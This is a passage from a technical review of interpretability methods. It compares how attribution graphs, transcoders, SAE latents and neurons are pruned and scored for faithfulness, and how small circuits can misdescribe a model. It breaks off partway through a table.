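With the default thresholds, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, while completeness falls by about 20 per cent. A graph with 2,000 nodes and two million edges would shrink to about 200 nodes and 4,000 edges. If the edges were spread evenly, removing nine tenths of the nodes would leave about 20,000 edges. Edge pruning would then remove about 16,000 of these, which would together have only about 2 per cent of the total edge score.

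Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of the node threshold using one prompt, which has the model complete the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 55 removes 181 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. Pruning further to 27 removes only 28 more but lowers completeness by another 0.12.

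Many pruned graphs are larger than these, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To explain a graph, the researchers manually group latents with similar roles and draw a diagram of the most interesting groups. They chose to score only the pruned graphs, not these much smaller diagrams, which are what most readers see. The diagrams often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as latents that activate when the prompt is a maths problem.

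Researchers can also get a smaller graph by training a sparser CLT. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared this approach with pruning in their 2025 replications and extensions of circuit tracing. For a given final sparsity, combining the two gave the best replacement scores. They recommend training with an L0 about 5 to 10 times the number of active latents wanted after pruning, so 100 to 200 for a final 20 per token. A lower L0 during training is therefore not always better if the graph will be pruned.

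### CLTs, transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues made most of their comparisons on a small 18-layer language model. Their largest CLT for it had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7 per cent.

The researchers also ran the 18-layer model with the CLT in place of its MLP layers, without correcting errors or freezing attention. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. They had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions.

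The two baselines were PLTs and the model's own neurons, with neuron activations below a threshold set to zero. CLTs had better reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability than PLTs, and both did much better than the neurons. However, Arora and colleagues later used neurons alone to get results similar to those of a CLT case study. For the graph comparisons, the researchers set the threshold at about the point where neurons were as interpretable as the latents in their smallest dictionaries.

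Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the graph scores more than any other change they tested. Adding latents also helped, but with diminishing returns. The paper gives these figures for example graphs with 10 million latents:

| Measure | CLT | PLT |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (prompt ending in "telephone") | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement (same prompt) | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average path length (prompt about capital cities) | 2.3 | 3.7 |

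The two types of graph have nearly the same completeness, so the difference in replacement score probably comes mainly from path length. In the simple chain above, replacement equals completeness raised to the power of the path length. This gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the PLT, close to the scores in the table. The calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt.

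In the PLT graph for a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, one path of length seven consists entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT graph shortens this path by replacing it with latents in the first layer.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs on GPT-2 small, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though they describe the PLTs as not dramatically worse.

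In their other results, two changes to the transcoders improved other measures of fit but not the replacement score. Training transcoders on the model's final output reduced the KL divergence but did not improve the replacement score. One likely reason is that this training lets errors in different layers cancel out, which improves the prediction but leaves the error nodes in the graph. Adding a direct linear connection to each PLT reduced its reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score on GPT-2 small.

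Reconstruction error and graph scores can also rank SAEs differently. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) compared attribution graphs for 300 conversations. A "nested" SAE had a slightly higher reconstruction error than an ordinary per-token SAE (0.167 compared with 0.162), but its graphs had the best completeness and replacement scores. The paper offers possible explanations but does not test them. Comparisons of decompositions should report graph scores alongside reconstruction error and KL divergence, because each can favour a different method.

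### Testing the graph with interventions

Completeness and replacement scores are computed from the graph's own edge weights, so they can't show whether the original model works the way the graph represents it. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues changed latents' activations and compared the effects with the graph's predictions.

They ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. A latent's influence predicted the effect on the model's output better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation. The influence of one latent on another also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the first changed the second. These results fairly strongly support using influence to decide which nodes to keep. But the correlation ignores the sign of each effect, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes excitation from inhibition.

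The case studies give more specific evidence. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a last digit of 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98 but kept its tens digit, as one would expect if the paths are separate.

Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Suppose the graph shows that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the probability of a word. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph, so only the later effects on C and the word really test the graph. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push latents to negative values to change the output.

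A broader test compared how the same small change affected later layers in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Both measures worsened over further layers. PLTs had similar cosine similarities.

In this test, larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and considerably worse on size, even though they had better completeness and replacement scores. A larger CLT can therefore reduce the share of the graph that error nodes account for without predicting the effects of interventions more accurately. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors explain much of the error in size.

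### Pruning before interpretation

Describing every latent takes a person or a language model a lot of work, even in a sparse graph. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) therefore select the important CLT latents before describing any, and describe only those. Unlike Ameisen and colleagues, they test the selection by running the replacement model with only the chosen latents.

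Each pruned graph keeps a fixed number K of latent occurrences per prompt, where an occurrence is one latent at one token position. The basic method, feature attribution patching (FAP), adapts edge attribution patching to CLT latents by summing each latent's estimated effects over all the places it writes to.

A second version, FAP-Synergy, also looks for latents that matter mainly in combination. If restoring either of two latents alone recovers 0.1 of the task score and restoring both recovers 0.5, their synergy is 0.3. FAP-Synergy uses these scores to rerank latents near the cutoff.

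The table gives the KL divergence from the original model at the last token for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on the task about John, Mary and the flowers (IOI).

| Selection method | Llama, K = 50 | Llama, K = 200 | Gemma, K = 50 | Gemma, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Patching, in the style of ACDC | 1.26 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
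| FAP | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.52 |

FAP-Synergy helps most when K is small, and by K = 200 it no longer has an advantage over FAP. Chen and colleagues report that on this task, FAP-Synergy with K = 50 matches the baselines with K = 75, which would reduce the work of interpretation by a third. This claim is about right for relevance patching, but the ACDC-style method does as well as FAP-Synergy on Gemma with K = 50. The choice of method hardly mattered on a Python documentation task with Gemma, where every method had a KL divergence between 0.40 and 0.43 at K = 50.

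The amount of work saved also depends on how many latents the prompts share. K limits the occurrences on a single prompt, but the researchers have to describe every distinct latent selected on any prompt. With K = 50 and 100 prompts, there could be 50 or fewer distinct latents if every prompt selects the same ones, or as many as 5,000 if no latent is selected twice.

With K = 50, the smallest selection size, FAP-Synergy had an average normalised faithfulness of 0.30 on Llama and 0.34 on Gemma. With K = 200, the averages were 0.43 and 0.55. Pruning first saves work, but a description of the 50 chosen latents would leave most of the task score unexplained.

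### What the edge count leaves out

Freezing attention removes one type of connection from the graph. The graph shows what information a head moves between tokens, but not why the head attends to those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. But no edges show that the model found "Sally" by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the main step in the computation.

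The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer back to the letter "B" in the prompt, but did not show how the model identified the date beside that letter as correct.

Neither score penalises these gaps, because frozen attention produces no error nodes. A graph could have a replacement score of 1 without explaining why any head attends where it does. The intervention tests don't detect the problem either, since they also keep attention fixed.

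Including these connections could make the graph much larger, because attention depends on pairs of active latents. If two positions each have 100 active latents, there are up to 10,000 pairs between them. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each token paired with itself, so a single head could have up to 2.1 million such interactions.

The graph also leaves out inactive latents, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. When the model answers a question about a famous person, the suppressed latents have no nodes in the default graph. Researchers can add them, but must first guess which of the millions of inactive latents matter.

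Later work has started to include attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that have a separate type of node for attention. The graphs are available for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their node and edge counts are not directly comparable with those of Anthropic's graphs, because these graphs include parts of the computation that Anthropic's method holds fixed.

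## Comparing methods on a sparsity–faithfulness frontier

A frontier plot compares two methods fairly only if they are tested with the same model, data, ablation, unit of counting, node-scoring method and treatment of reconstruction error, and tuned with about the same effort. Few of the comparisons described so far meet all these conditions. A dispute over whether a model's own neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE latents do shows how much these choices matter.

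### Latents and neurons in Pythia-70M

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared the two on subject–verb agreement, where the model should continue "The parents" with "are", not "is". They used four sentence types, some with a distracting noun, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They scored each node with integrated gradients, kept those above a threshold and mean-ablated the others.

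With SAE latents as nodes, fewer than 100 accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while with neurons it took about 1,500 to account for half. Latents also did better on completeness, since ablating a few of them destroyed the behaviour, while doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds.

These figures are averages, and some sentence types were harder than others. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes but a faithfulness of only 0.21.

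The comparison also depends on an unusual definition of a neuron. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single entry of the vectors their SAEs reconstruct, which are the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. They did not include the neurons inside MLP layers, whose activations are the nonlinear function's direct outputs.

### Changing the neuron baseline

Arora and colleagues ran the same benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose each circuit using 300 pairs of prompts and tested it on 40 others. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries.

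The reason is probably that each neuron in an MLP layer writes to many entries of the layer's output. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output direction of (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1) adds (1, −0.6, 0.8, 0.2) to the output. Keeping this contribution takes one node if the nodes are neurons and four if they are output entries. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 entries, and a neuron will usually write to nearly all of them. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which favours learning useful distinctions in single neurons, while nothing comparable favours single output entries.

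Changing the baseline closed most of the gap, but SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits.

### Changing the scoring method

Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which they developed at the same time as another group. RelP scores nodes in four steps:

1. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors, as in an attribution graph.
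2. Replace each remaining nonlinear function with a straight line through zero that gives the same output.
3. Halve the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two signals together.
4. Compute the gradient of the task score and multiply it by the change in the node's activation between the original and altered prompts.

Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28 that number is 0.22, so the output is −0.28. The slope there is almost zero, so an ordinary gradient attributes almost none of the output to the input. RelP treats the 0.22 as a constant, so it attributes the full −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28 to the input.

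The halving prevents double counting. In Llama's MLP layers, each neuron's activation is the product of two signals. If the signals are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each signal by its own gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, a total of 12. Halving brings the total back to 6.

RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten in these experiments. RelP's linear approximations affect only the choice of nodes, because Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model. With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

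The new scores improved circuits of MLP neurons, MLP output entries and residual stream entries. They improved circuits of SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, and did not improve those of SAEs on the residual stream. A ranking of decompositions therefore depends partly on how well the scoring method suits each one. Arora and colleagues similarly criticize the neuron baseline in Anthropic's circuit tracing, which selected neurons by the size of their activations rather than their estimated effect on the output.

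| | Pythia-70M study | Llama 3.1 8B study |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron baseline | Entries of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream | Neurons inside MLP layers |
| SAE size | 64 latents per vector entry | 8 latents per vector entry |
| Node scores | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, then RelP |
| SAE errors | Count as nodes, with extra tests that leave them out | Count as nodes |
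| Neuron circuits | About 1,500 nodes for half the performance | About 200 nodes for nearly all of it |

The last row doesn't show how far the earlier result was wrong, because too many things changed between the studies. The earlier result may still hold for Pythia-70M. Llama's MLP layers are designed differently from Pythia's, and Arora and colleagues suggest that Llama's design may itself favour sparse neurons.

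The finding also holds, in a weaker form, for Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. On the smaller model, MLP neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. Arora and colleagues say the neurons are competitive with SAEs and substantially close the gap, but they do not claim the two are equal. SAEs with about 65,000 latents gave circuits about the same size as SAEs with 16,000.

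### Reconstruction errors as nodes

In the Pythia-70M study, the SAEs' reconstruction errors were 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Researchers can leave every error in place, ablate them all, or treat each one as a node that the circuit may include. Both studies treated the errors as nodes in their main comparison.

Measuring circuit size by node count favors SAEs because an error node adds 1 to the count, just as a latent does. In Llama 3.1 8B, each error node is a vector of 4,096 numbers with no interpretation. A circuit with 190 latents and 10 error nodes therefore has the same size as one with 200 neurons, although its error nodes hold 40,960 unexplained numbers. Neuron circuits have no error nodes because the neurons are part of the original model.

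Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes can't be fairly compared with neurons, so they also tested circuits without them. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did limited damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. A frontier plot should show results with and without error nodes, because the gap measures how much of the score depends on the unexplained part of the activations.

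The choice of nodes also determines how much of the network still runs when all the nodes are ablated. If the nodes are MLP neurons, the attention layers keep running, and normalised faithfulness measures only what the neurons add. If the nodes are entries of the residual stream, nearly everything passes through them. The fairest comparison for MLP neurons is therefore an SAE on the MLP outputs, or a transcoder, which Arora and colleagues did not include.

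### Neurons and transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compare transcoders with MLPs that keep only the k strongest neurons in each layer at each token. They set k to match the transcoders' L0 and count each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative.

Which method does better depends on how faithfulness is measured. On Gemma 3 4B, pruning the neurons alone gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear map per layer to correct the pruned output. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a much higher FVU.

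The linear map's training rewarded a low KL divergence, and the paper describes no such correction for the transcoders. VPD's lead over transcoders depended on the same kind of imbalance. The map adds no nodes because it can be merged into the directions that the neurons write, but this also weakens one argument for neurons, since those directions are then no longer the original model's.

Many transcoder latents are near-copies of neurons, which resolves part of the dispute. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, these latents made up 6 to 37 per cent of the dictionary but 58 to 83 per cent of all activations. They were much rarer in early layers, so the two decompositions differ most there.

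### The best case for learned features

A node count doesn't measure how easily a person can understand each node. Crowdworkers in the Pythia-70M study rated latents significantly more interpretable than neurons, and latents from the circuits more interpretable than random latents.

In the same study, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found a circuit of 67 latents, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, this raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent and lowered its agreement with gender from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, where chance is 50.

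They could not repeat this with neurons, because hardly any were interpretable enough to judge. Ablating 55 neurons chosen with the help of the balanced labels gave 75.5 per cent for the profession and 73.2 for gender. The neurons in this study were vector entries, so the result is good evidence that latents can be more useful than vector entries, but it doesn't settle whether they are more useful than MLP neurons.

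Newer evidence does use MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for single units that detect 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they checked whether it appeared in the text that most strongly activated the best unit. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 per cent of phrases with a transcoder and for none with neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the rates were 21.7 per cent for one transcoder, 2.6 per cent for another trained with a different objective, and 0.6 per cent for neurons. Transcoders can therefore represent specific concepts that no single neuron does, but some do so far better than others.

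A language model could tell neurons apart about as well as transcoder latents when given only their strongest activations, but less well when given examples from the whole activation range. Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons in attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, but transcoders trained with TopK did not.

Arora and colleagues traced how a Llama model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and found groups of neurons for each step. Scaling a single neuron up or down changed the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. But the automatically generated graph for the Dallas question had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. They accept that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

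Any comparison of sparse decompositions should therefore include neurons as a baseline, as Arora and colleagues recommend. However, similar node counts on one grammatical task are not enough evidence that learned features are unnecessary.

### Equal node counts and unequal graphs

As with active latents, two circuits with the same number of nodes can have very different numbers of edges. For example, 200 neurons can have up to 19,900 edges between them. The result for Llama 3.1 8B therefore shows that few neurons matter, but not that their connections are sparse.

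Arora and colleagues tested edges separately. They scored the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept the strongest. The best of the three scoring methods they tried needed about 100,000 edges, far too many for anyone to read, to reach a faithfulness of over 80 per cent.

The paper describes 100,000 edges as 10 per cent of the candidates, but it also says there are up to 500,000 candidates, which would make the share at least 20 per cent. The upper limit is right, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs. The true total is lower because neurons in the same layer can't feed each other, so the share would be even higher. The 10 per cent figure may count every pair in both directions, which gives about a million candidates, or the circuit may have had only about 50,000 edges. The number of edges matters more than the share, because the share depends on the decision to start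 with 1,000 neurons.

It is also unclear what the test did to a pruned edge. The paper defines mean ablation only for nodes, and it removes a neuron once all the neuron's incoming or all its outgoing edges are pruned. If the test ablated only those neurons, a pruned edge between two remaining neurons still carried its signal. The score would then show which neurons the model needs, but not whether it needs the pruned edges.

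Edge counts also depend on whether an edge stands for a direct effect or a total one. Suppose neuron A affects C only through B. Scoring total effects gives A an edge to C as well as to B, so the graph counts the same influence twice. The best of the three methods was the version of RelP that scores only direct effects, by blocking routes through intermediate MLP layers.

All three methods in this experiment used neurons, so the experiment gives no edge count for SAE latents. A claim that neuron graphs and SAE-latent graphs are equally sparse would need that count, measured at the same faithfulness and by ablating single edges in the same way.

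### Curves that cross

Claims such as "100 times smaller" compare two curves at one level of faithfulness. The invented figures below show how many nodes two methods need to reach each of four levels.

| Faithfulness | Nodes, method A | Nodes, method B | Smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 200 | A, by a factor of 10 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 400 | A, by a factor of 4 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 500 | Neither |
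| 0.95 | 2,000 | 800 | B, by a factor of 2.5 |

A paper could truthfully report that A's circuits are 10 times smaller or that B's are 2.5 times smaller, depending on the faithfulness level at which it compares them. The Pareto frontier for the two methods together follows A up to a faithfulness of 0.90 and B above it. A is therefore better for a rough sketch of the mechanism, and B is better for accounting for nearly all of the behaviour.

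One can also fix the size and compare faithfulness. With 100 nodes, A reaches 0.80 and B is below 0.50. With 800 nodes, B reaches 0.95 and A is between 0.90 and 0.95. A large ratio of sizes can therefore correspond to a small difference in faithfulness, especially at high faithfulness, where the curves are flat.

The Pythia-70M figures imply that circuits need at least 15 times as many neurons as latents, but only at about half of the model's performance. The 16-fold difference between dense and weight-sparse models is a stronger claim because it stayed roughly the same over a range of task losses. Summary scores such as CPR and CMD avoid choosing a single target, but averaging over all circuit sizes can hide the fact that two methods' curves cross.

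Some curves never reach the target faithfulness. If an SAE circuit without error nodes levels off at 0.85, there is no ratio to report at 0.90. Omitting such a method from the comparison at that target would hide its main weakness.

### Seeds, error bars and tuning

With only 40 test prompts, chance can determine which of two similar methods scores higher. Suppose a circuit's faithfulness varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is 0.3/√40, or about 0.05, so a 95 per cent interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the average. Scores of 0.85 and 0.90 could easily differ by chance, although testing both methods on the same prompts and averaging the differences would usually narrow the interval for the difference between them.

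A small error in faithfulness can lead to a large error in the estimated circuit size. In the table above, method A needs four times as many nodes to reach a faithfulness of 0.95 as it does to reach 0.90. Error bars on circuit size should therefore come from repeating the whole procedure, with new prompts and newly chosen nodes, and recording the size each time.

Dictionaries add another source of variation, because training with a different random seed gives different latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in the seed. About 30 per cent of latents (9,800) had a close match in the other run when the dictionary had about 32,000 latents, compared with about 2 per cent (22,000) when it had a million. In the smaller dictionary, more than three quarters of the matched latents were neuron features.

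Two training runs of the same dictionary could therefore have almost identical frontiers and still describe the network with different parts. Neurons don't have this problem, since retraining a dictionary doesn't change them. The problem may be less severe for Gemma Scope-type transcoders, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found a substantial number of stable latents that were not neuron features.

Differences in tuning can be just as important. Arora and colleagues also tested RelP on the MIB benchmark, where the nodes are attention heads and whole MLP layers. These are CMD scores for Llama 3.1, so lower is better.

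| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random circuits | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The researchers conclude that RelP is the best method on the benchmark, but plain EAP has the same average to two decimal places. RelP has the sole top score only on the hard science questions, and both other methods beat it on the easy ones. Its scores are averages over three seeds, and the table doesn't show their spread. The researchers also report the best of several RelP variants and take the other methods' scores from the benchmark's own paper. With differences this small, trying more variants could account for the whole advantage.

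The last row is a useful control because it shows the score a method gets without using any information about the network. A second control is to reset the model's weights to random values. Jacobian SAEs passed a version of this test, although the change in scale makes the result hard to interpret. The second control doesn't suit task circuits, because a random network can't distinguish "is" from "are" and the denominator of normalised faithfulness would be almost zero. It works better for measures that don't need a task, such as KL divergence per active latent or the number of strong connections.

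### Jacobian SAEs and transcoders

Farnik and colleagues argue that some methods can't be placed on the same frontier. To their knowledge, there is no meaningful way to compare Jacobian SAEs and transcoders numerically, at least without a great deal of work on general automated methods for judging explanations of MLP circuits.

Their reason is that the two methods are used to learn different things about a layer. A Jacobian SAE makes the connections between input and output features sparse, which identifies the few input features the layer used to compute an output feature. A transcoder makes the units in the middle sparse. Each transcoder latent indicates that the layer does some computation related to a concept, but it reads from the whole input vector and writes to the whole output vector.

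This is a good objection to comparing raw edge counts, but other comparisons are still possible because both methods are meant to describe the same function, from the layer's input to its output. We can replace the layer with each substitute and measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the modified model's. We can also compare how each substitute responds to small changes in the input.

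Shabalin and Piotrowski already do the second for transcoders and neurons. They compute the Jacobians of the original layer and its substitute, both in terms of the ordinary input and output vectors, and take the cosine similarity between them. Multiplying a Jacobian by a positive constant doesn't change this similarity, so the measure avoids the scale problem that affects L1 mass and thresholds.

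In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for a Gemma Scope transcoder. Its neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, and its other latents alone scored about 0.05. Pruned neurons with the same L0 did as well or better in late layers. However, this test favors pruned neurons, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over all its neurons and pruning keeps some of the terms.

The same test could include Jacobian SAEs. For small changes, each method's substitute for the layer is a product of three matrices:

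substitute's Jacobian = (directions written) × (connections) × (directions read)

In a Jacobian SAE with 32 active latents on each side, the middle matrix is the 32 × 32 latent Jacobian, which has up to 1,024 nonzero entries. In a transcoder with 32 active latents, each latent connects only to itself, so the middle matrix has only 32 nonzero entries. For either method, setting the weakest entries to zero would give a curve of similarity against the number of connections.

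The formula also shows that the objection is partly right. The transcoder has fewer connections by construction because it can use any directions to read and write, whereas the Jacobian SAE must use directions that also reconstruct the layer's input and output. This constraint allows readers to treat the Jacobian SAE's latents as features. A comparison that ignored it would favor the transcoder for doing a less constrained task.

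One remedy is to describe the inputs and outputs of both methods with the same features. With a shared SAE at each end, a path through the transcoder runs from an input feature to a transcoder latent to an output feature. If 32 of each are active, the transcoder graph has up to 2,048 edges, while a direct map from input to output features has up to 1,024. Researchers could then prune both graphs to the same KL divergence and count the remaining edges. The choice of SAEs might favour one method, so they would need to repeat the test with several sets of SAEs.

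The count should also cover many inputs, because a latent Jacobian can change at every token while a transcoder's directions stay fixed. Suppose a Jacobian SAE needs 50 connections per token and a transcoder path needs 80. Over 1,000 tokens, the Jacobian SAE may need up to 50,000 separate values. If the transcoder reuses the same 5,000 connections throughout, it needs 37,000 values, including 32 activations per token.

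Better automated interpretability scores would not be enough on their own. Farnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which ordinary SAEs scored about as well on randomly initialised transformers as on trained ones. A more demanding test would give a person or a language model the feature descriptions and a fixed number of connections, and ask for a prediction of how the output features change when one input feature changes. Running the original layer gives the correct answer, whichever method produced the graph.

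## Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can be small, easy to read and accurate on its task, and still work differently from the model it came from. The clearest evidence comes from a 2026 replication of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse work. It repeated their training and pruning on small models of simple English stories, then compared the circuits with the models.

### Three tasks in English

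In the first task, the model predicts a pronoun. It should continue "when Rita went home," with "she" and "when Leo went home," with "he". The prompts use ten common names, five male and five female. The second task is a simplified version of the one about John, Mary and the flowers. The word after "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" should be "her", because the pronoun has to match the first name. In the third task, the model predicts whether a short sentence ends in a full stop or a question mark.

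The main result of Gao and colleagues mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the weight-sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, this was true of only two of the sparse models, and the difference was smaller.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In one circuit for the second task, an attention head attends mainly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is, and copies a signal for that name's gender. If the name is female, the signal lowers the score of "him". This is a sensible algorithm, and neither the circuit's size nor its loss gives any reason to doubt that the model uses it.

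The author used zero ablation instead of the original method's mean ablation, and kept it for the rest of the project because it gave smaller circuits at the same loss in nearly every comparison.

### How the circuits differ from the models

To test whether pruning could find a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform, the author changed the correct answers on the pronoun task to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means an accuracy of over 95 per cent. The real task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative. But finding a 30-node circuit with a low loss doesn't show that the model performs the task.

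The search has many possible circuits to choose from. If a model has 10,000 nodes, there are about 2^290 ways to keep 30 of them. The nonsense task pairs each of ten names with one of two words, so there are only 2^10 ways to assign the words. Most selections of nodes are useless, but the search only has to find one that works. Earlier work on vision similarly found masks that gave good accuracy even in networks with random weights.

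A circuit can also leave out an important step. In the original model, one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that produce this pattern, so the head attends equally to every token, and the circuit doesn't show how the model finds the name. The circuit still gets the right answer because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. For example, if the name's signal is 3 and the other five tokens have signals of 0, equal attention passes on the average, 0.5, which is weaker than the original signal but has the right sign.

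Nodes can also change their roles when pruning removes their neighbours. One node in a two-name circuit tracks the first name's gender at the last token, but in the full model its value there doesn't depend on the first name. A node in a punctuation circuit separates questions from other sentences, but in the full model its value on the last token doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Another node is negative for female names in the circuit and positive for male names in the full model. This is a weaker example, because in both the circuit and the full model the node's value is higher for male names than for female ones.

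The most serious problem is that circuits can make wrong predictions about new prompts. The two-name prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well:

- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

The two rules give different pronouns when both names have the same gender. After "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". The full model scored 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts, so it must rely mainly on the first rule.

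Pruning this model 100 times with different starting masks and data orders produced 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits scored close to 0 on same-gender prompts, which means they used the second rule. Runs with identical settings therefore led to opposite predictions about the model, although all 77 would count as successes on a plot of circuit size against task loss.

### Normalisation and the choice of ablation

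The model's last normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, may partly explain this. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.5 in the direction that favours the right answer, and the whole vector has a size of 10. The nodes add 5 in total, which becomes a signal of 0.5 after division by 10. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes and the vector shrinks to a size of 1, the signal is still 0.5, so that one node appears to have the same effect as all ten.

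To prevent this, the author froze the scaling factors, reusing the original model's values in the pruned one. Circuits became much larger at the same loss, as expected under this explanation. Freezing also improved scores on same-gender prompts in the model with a residual stream of 3,072 entries, but it worsened them in a smaller model with 1,024 entries, which surprised the author. Each set of 100 runs shared the same tuned settings, so an unlucky choice could have affected a whole set. The author still thinks freezing is right in principle, but it doesn't reliably fix the problem.

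Zero ablation may also have made these faults worse. The author suspects that mean ablation would have produced more faithful circuits, but that they would have had about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Researchers would need to repeat the four tests with mean ablation to find out how far the published Python circuits have the same faults.

The author also tried a more direct score, the share of the model's 20 most important nodes that the circuit includes. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes had activations with no clear meaning and may serve only to keep later layers within their normal range, so the author doesn't fully trust this measure either.

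As the author notes, these findings count against the pruning algorithm, not against training models with sparse weights. The author proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether weight-sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### Parts that cancel out

A pruned circuit can also match the model by leaving out parts whose effects cancel. Suppose three parts contribute +6, −6 and +2 to an output, for a total of 2. A circuit with only the last part also gives 2, so it has perfect faithfulness and one node.

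| Excluded parts left on | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
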